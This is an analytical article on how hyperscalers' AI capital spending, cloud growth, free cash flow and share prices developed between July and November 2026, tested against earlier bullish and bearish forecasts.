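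## What spending, profits and share prices did after July

In July, Roberts told readers to judge the hyperscalers by the results due on 29 and 30 July. His tests were growth of 39–40% at Azure and about 28% at AWS, along with Meta's advertising revenue and each company's capex and free cash flow. The companies easily passed the growth tests, but most did worse on cash.

### The July tests

Azure grew 43%, above the 39.6% analysts expected, according to 李丹 in *微软上季业绩全面超预期，云收入增超40%，AI资本支出翻倍*. AWS grew 37%. Meta (2026) reported that its advertising revenue rose 27% to $59.4 billion, as it showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each.

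Microsoft spent $41.0 billion on capex in the quarter and still had $19.6 billion of free cash flow (Nordqvist, 2026, *The AI build-out is costing hundreds of billions. Who is paying?*). Meta spent $31.1 billion, and its free cash flow fell from $8.5 billion a year earlier to $0.8 billion. Amazon raised its capex plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion.

Microsoft's shares rose 9% in after-hours trading. CBINEWS's *微软股价盘后飙升9%* (2026) attributed the rise partly to relief that the company had not increased its spending plan. That morning, in Interactive Brokers' *AI Capex Hits a Tipping Point as Investors Demand More Corporate Discipline* (2026), Christine Short of the data firm Wall Street Horizon had argued that investors were punishing companies for heavy capex despite strong earnings. The rise in Microsoft's shares fits her argument, although its faster cloud growth was also a good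 reason to buy.

### How Microsoft's forecast fell by $15 billion

Microsoft had expected annual capex of about $190 billion. In July its finance chief, Amy Hood, lowered the figure to about $175 billion but kept the plan unchanged. CBINEWS reported that Microsoft was extending the useful life of new offices and data centers from 15 years to 25, and that more of its leases would become operating leases.

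Microsoft counts finance leases as capex because they resemble buying a building with a loan. It does not count operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. American companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's life if the building lasts 15 years, but only 60% if it lasts 25. With the longer life, the lease can therefore fall outside capex, even though Microsoft pays the same rent.

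In the same quarter, Microsoft added more than $130 billion of data center leases that had not yet begun, according to 信報財經新聞's *美股業績丨微軟季度Azure雲端收入增逾40% 資本開支少於預期* (2026). Its commitments were growing quickly, although an investor who compared only the two capex forecasts would have concluded that it was becoming more cautious.

### Spending plans in October

The companies next reported results, for July to September, in the second half of October. The table compares their plans with those they had given in July.

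| Company | Third-quarter capex ($bn) | 2026 guidance in July ($bn) | 2026 guidance in October ($bn) | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | No cut reported | To "increase significantly" |
| Amazon | 75.9 | 220 | 220 | To rise significantly |
| Meta | 34.9 | 130–145 | 135–145 | No figure in the results coverage |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 175 | 170 | Faster growth in the first half |

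Amazon's figures come from Wallstreetcn, and Meta's come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised details of the company's 2027 plan with the next results, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026).

Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its plans don't cover the same period as the others'. Ma cited a projection that all five hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026. The other four planned to spend about $730 billion in total, based on the middle of each range and Alphabet's July guidance. That leaves up to $70 billion for Oracle, though this estimate is rough because the projection may define capex differently from the companies.

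Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its figure, because suppliers had delivered some capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same $5 billion. The four companies' combined plans hardly changed between July and October, so Dowd's warning that the party was about to end had not come true for spending.

The quarterly figures are more favorable to Dowd. His "second derivative" concerns whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, and growth slowed in the third quarter. Alphabet's capex rose by $9.2 billion in the second quarter and $6.5 billion in the third. Meta's increase shrank from $11.2 billion to $3.8 billion over the same period.

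The companies' guidance implies that this slowdown will be short. The last column below shows what each company would have to spend in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast. Alphabet's figure is based on its July range.

| Company | Second quarter ($bn) | Third quarter ($bn) | Fourth quarter, implied ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 44.9 | 51.4 | 63–73 |
| Meta | 31.1 | 34.9 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | 41.0 | 45.2 | More than 50 |

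Meta would need to increase its spending by at least 41% in one quarter. It could easily miss that target if deliveries are late, as they were at Microsoft. The miss would look like a slowdown even if Meta had not canceled anything.

### Cash flow got worse

Alphabet's third-quarter operating cash flow was $42.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), which left free cash flow at −$9.1 billion, down from −$5.9 billion in the second quarter. Free cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was −$4.9 billion, making the full-year forecast of roughly $8 billion that Roberts cited in August almost impossible to reach. With its planned spending, Alphabet would need at least $76 billion of operating cash flow in the fourth quarter to reach it, and its best recent quarter produced $52.4 billion.

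Amazon's position changed more. In July, Roberts had cited its twelve-month free cash flow of $1.2 billion as an example of heavy investment keeping free cash flow low. By September, the twelve-month figure was −$42.4 billion. Operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), but Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment over the same period.

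Roberts's reading of Amazon still holds, because a failing business would not have rising operating cash flow. But it is less reassuring than it was in July, since Amazon now has to draw on savings or outside money to pay for its plans. Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, at −$2.1 billion, while Microsoft's stayed positive.

### Profits held up at the cloud companies

Cloud growth sped up at all three of the large providers.

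| Cloud business | Growth, second quarter | Growth, third quarter | Third-quarter revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 82% | 103% | 30.7 |
| Microsoft Azure | 43% | 48% | 33.2 |
| Amazon AWS | 37% | 39% | 46.0 |

AWS also became more profitable. Its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, or from about 35% of its revenue to 39%. These figures are after depreciation, so the charges on new equipment had not yet exceeded the revenue from it. Microsoft's operating income rose 21%, slightly faster than its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

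Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. From its current rate of $184 billion a year, AWS would have to grow about 40% annually to get there in five years, but only 18% to get there in ten. The two-year forecast therefore requires faster growth in the near term, and investors can check it much sooner.

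Microsoft's new contracts were less impressive than its revenue. Commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, when Microsoft signed one very large Azure order, 凤凰网 reported. Its backlog was $677 billion, up 73% in a year but $1 billion lower than in July. The backlog had stopped growing while capex kept rising, although a single flat quarter is weak evidence of falling demand, particularly when Microsoft says it cannot serve all its customers.

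Alphabet's operating income fell slightly from the second quarter, to about $40.5 billion, although revenue rose by nearly $8 billion. Growth in Google Search slowed from 17% to 12%. The company also lost $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies, reversing a small part of the second quarter's paper gain. Excluding gains and losses on those shares, it earned $2.67 a share, down from $2.85 in the second quarter.

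Meta's operating income fell 37%, mainly because of a $10 billion legal settlement. Gerut reported that without the settlement, it would have been $22.9 billion, about 12% more than a year earlier. Meta's revenue grew more than twice as fast, so AI was reducing its profit margin.

Depreciation explains only part of this. Meta's second-quarter costs were $15.0 billion higher than a year earlier, and depreciation and amortization accounted for $2.0 billion of the increase. Research and development costs, which include some of that depreciation, rose by $8.7 billion. The depreciation Roberts described was starting to show up in Meta's results, but the company's other spending was hurting profits more.

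It is too early to judge Roberts's main warning, because he expected the large charges between 2027 and 2029. Microsoft's purchases suggest that those charges are getting closer. About three-quarters of its capex in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from two-thirds in the second. The roughly $34 billion of equipment it bought in those three months adds $5.7 billion to its yearly depreciation if the equipment lasts six years. The share rose partly because the change in lease accounting takes some buildings out of capex.

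### Alphabet's worst day

Share prices moved in different directions after these results. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, and Microsoft's rose about 3% a week later. Alphabet's fell 12–13% on 29 October, their worst day on record, and the company lost more than $500 billion of market value. Amazon's fell 7% after hours that evening, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

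The fall left Alphabet's shares at about $285, 30% below the 52-week high of $408.61 reported in 凤凰网科技's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Most of the decline from that high came before the October results, since the shares closed at $324.89 the day before the fall.

AI spending was only one reason for these losses. Alphabet's revenue and earnings missed forecasts, and David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said investors needed to see Search "accelerating, not decelerating" while they worried that AI might replace it. Amazon's total sales also missed forecasts, and the company gave a cautious outlook for the holiday season. Its online store sales grew 2%, partly because most of its Prime Day sales had moved into the previous quarter.

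Roberts had advised buying companies whose cloud growth and backlog justified their spending. Alphabet was an outstanding candidate by that test in October, because its cloud revenue had doubled in a year, but its shares had their worst day ever. Shares in Meta, which his firm avoided because it has no cloud business, rose. Roberts had said that further falls over the next quarter or two would not surprise him. His advice was meant for several years, so a few days of trading cannot refute it, but strong cloud growth did not protect Alphabet's shareholders in the short run.

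Companies were also asking investors for large sums. Ma reported that in one week SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. When a company sells new shares, each existing share has a claim on a smaller fraction of future profits, so profit per share falls unless the money raised earns enough to make up for it.

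### Chipmakers fall in November

The sell-off spread to chipmakers. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, chip and AI stocks fell sharply. *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that by the next morning Nvidia's shares had fallen 20.8% in a month, including 11.3% in the last week, even after rebounding 4.3% from the previous day's close. They were up less than 2% since the start of the year.

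The November sell-off was closer to what Dowd had predicted than the fall on 23 July was. Chipmakers' shares had barely moved in July, but in November investors sold shares in the main supplier of the equipment, as they would if they now expected it to get fewer orders than before.

Commentators gave several explanations. Eric Weiner, a senior editor at Bloomberg, blamed politics. He said the companies that build and use data centers had given their money to Republicans, so newly Democratic-led states had little reason to welcome them. He also said investors had paid for huge growth and were now paying for incremental growth. Jim Cramer, the CNBC host, thought investors had overreacted and that Nvidia was a bargain at less than 12 times its expected earnings for the next year.

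Cramer's figure for Nvidia, 12 times next year's earnings, could also be a warning that its profits won't last. The S&P 500 traded at about 22 times expected earnings in July, and investors rarely pay so much less for a faster-growing company unless they have that doubt. If Nvidia's earnings fell by half after 2027, someone who had bought at Cramer's multiple would have paid 24 times the lower earnings.

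Timna Tanners, who covers metals companies for Wells Fargo, thought builders would find it hard to change spending already in place, so the real test would come in 2028. Roberts gave the same year for a possible oversupply of power.

The rest of the stock market did better than the largest technology companies. Liz Ann Sonders of the brokerage Charles Schwab said about 75% of the companies in the S&P 500 had beaten the index over the past month, up from 17% a few weeks earlier. Investors were moving money between industries more than leaving the stock market. This doesn't fit Dowd's prediction that the concentration of the index in AI companies would bring everything down together.

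### The S&P 500 against Roberts's warning levels

The S&P 500 closed at 7,411.98 on 24 July, the day after Alphabet's first fall. Roberts named two warning levels below that close, 7,266 (2.0% lower) and 7,001 (5.5% lower).

Share prices recovered somewhat after 5 November, but unevenly. The S&P 500 was at 7,368.20 in a market quotation published with Thoelcke's article, from some time between 6 November and early December. That was 0.6% below the July close and above both of Roberts's levels. On 19 November, however, American stock indexes reached seven-month lows, so the S&P 500 was below its July close that day. A small further fall would have broken the first of Roberts's levels.

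In the spring, Dowd had forecast a fall of 20–30% within three to six months. A 20% fall from the 24 July close would have taken the index to about 5,930. At 7,368, it was less than a twentieth of the way there, though Nvidia and Alphabet shares had each seen a fall of the size Dowd described.

### Why profits can fall while spending rises

Some bears no longer argued that capex would fall. On 12 November, Elliott (2026) argued in *Past Peak AI Capex Growth* that the AI buildout would go from supporting earnings growth to dragging on it over the coming years. This argument requires only that spending grow more slowly. He also thought investors were wrong to expect the recent extraordinary results to continue far into the future.

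Suppose one chip supplier sells everything its customers buy, so its sales equal their capex. It keeps two-thirds of its sales as profit, as in the earlier chipmaker example. The customers spread the cost of the chips over six years and take a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase. The last column is the supplier's profit minus the customers' depreciation, before counting any revenue from AI.

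| Year | Capex and supplier's sales ($bn) | Supplier's profit ($bn) | Customers' depreciation ($bn) | Combined effect on profits ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 240 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 360 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 420 | 280 | 190 | 90 |
| 5 | 420 | 280 | 260 | 20 |

In year 4 capex reaches a record and the supplier has its best year yet, but the combined effect on profits falls by $30 billion because the supplier's profit grows by $40 billion while depreciation grows by $70 billion. In year 5 capex stays level, and the combined effect falls by another $70 billion.

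Each extra dollar of capex adds 67 cents to the supplier's profit once, but each dollar spent on chips adds 17 cents a year to depreciation for the next six years. On these assumptions, capex has to grow by more than a third each year to keep the combined effect rising.

Forecasts for 2027 fall on both sides of that threshold. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told clients that analysts expected capex of $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, an increase of 52%. The projection Ma cited is $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, which means growth of about 25% in 2027 and none in the following three years. The drag Elliott describes could begin in 2027 if that projection is right, but he is early if the analysts are right about that year.

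The threshold could be higher or lower than a third. Buildings depreciate much more slowly than chips, which lowers it, but construction companies earn thinner margins than chipmakers, which raises it. More importantly, the table leaves out AI revenue. To keep total profits level, the customers in the example would need $30 billion more AI revenue after running costs in year 4, and another $70 billion in year 5. They may well get it, since AWS alone was earning $6.4 billion more operating income per quarter than a year earlier, or about $26 billion a year. Elliott's argument therefore depends on revenue, as the older bearish arguments do.

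The same arithmetic applies to the economy. Skanda Amarnath said on a Bloomberg podcast about the elections that AI-sensitive spending on hardware, software and industrial equipment was close to 8% of GDP. If that spending grows 20% in a year, it adds about 1.6 percentage points to GDP growth, before subtracting imported equipment, but it adds nothing if it stays level. Amarnath also doubted that a slowdown would be gradual, describing AI capex as "on or off". The contracts and long delivery times that Tanners had in mind make a sudden stop less likely, at least before 2028.

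A slowdown would improve the hyperscalers' free cash flow, as Short pointed out in July. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expected a slower buildout to ease inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates, according to Ma. Lower rates would benefit companies with no connection to AI, which may be one reason for the rest of the market to hold up better than Nvidia.

### Slower growth in computing capacity

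Spending in dollars depends on both the amount of equipment bought and its price. The research group Epoch AI (2026) measured the equipment more directly in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* by estimating the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months.

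Percentage growth had therefore slowed long before Dowd wrote, but each year's increase was larger than the last. If chip sales start at 100 units of computing power a quarter, grow sixfold in the first year and then 2.5-fold in each of the next two, the yearly increase goes from 500 units to 900 and then to 2,250. An investor who sold shares in the second year because growth had slowed would have missed most of the expansion.

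Epoch AI's estimates show no quarter in which chipmakers sold less computing power than in the quarter before, but the estimates stop in mid-2026, before the autumn sell-off.

Capacity can also keep growing quickly even if spending grows more slowly. Hyperscaler capex roughly doubled in 2026, while the computing power sold was growing 2.5-fold, so each unit of computing cost about 20% less than a year earlier. The 20% figure is approximate because capex includes buildings and Epoch AI counts chips sold to everyone, not just hyperscalers. If capex grew by only 25% in 2027 and the cost of computing fell by another 20%, the hyperscalers could still buy about 56% more computing power than in 2026. The slower spending growth might disappoint chipmakers' shareholders, but AI customers would have far more capacity available, and the hyperscalers would have to find buyers for it.
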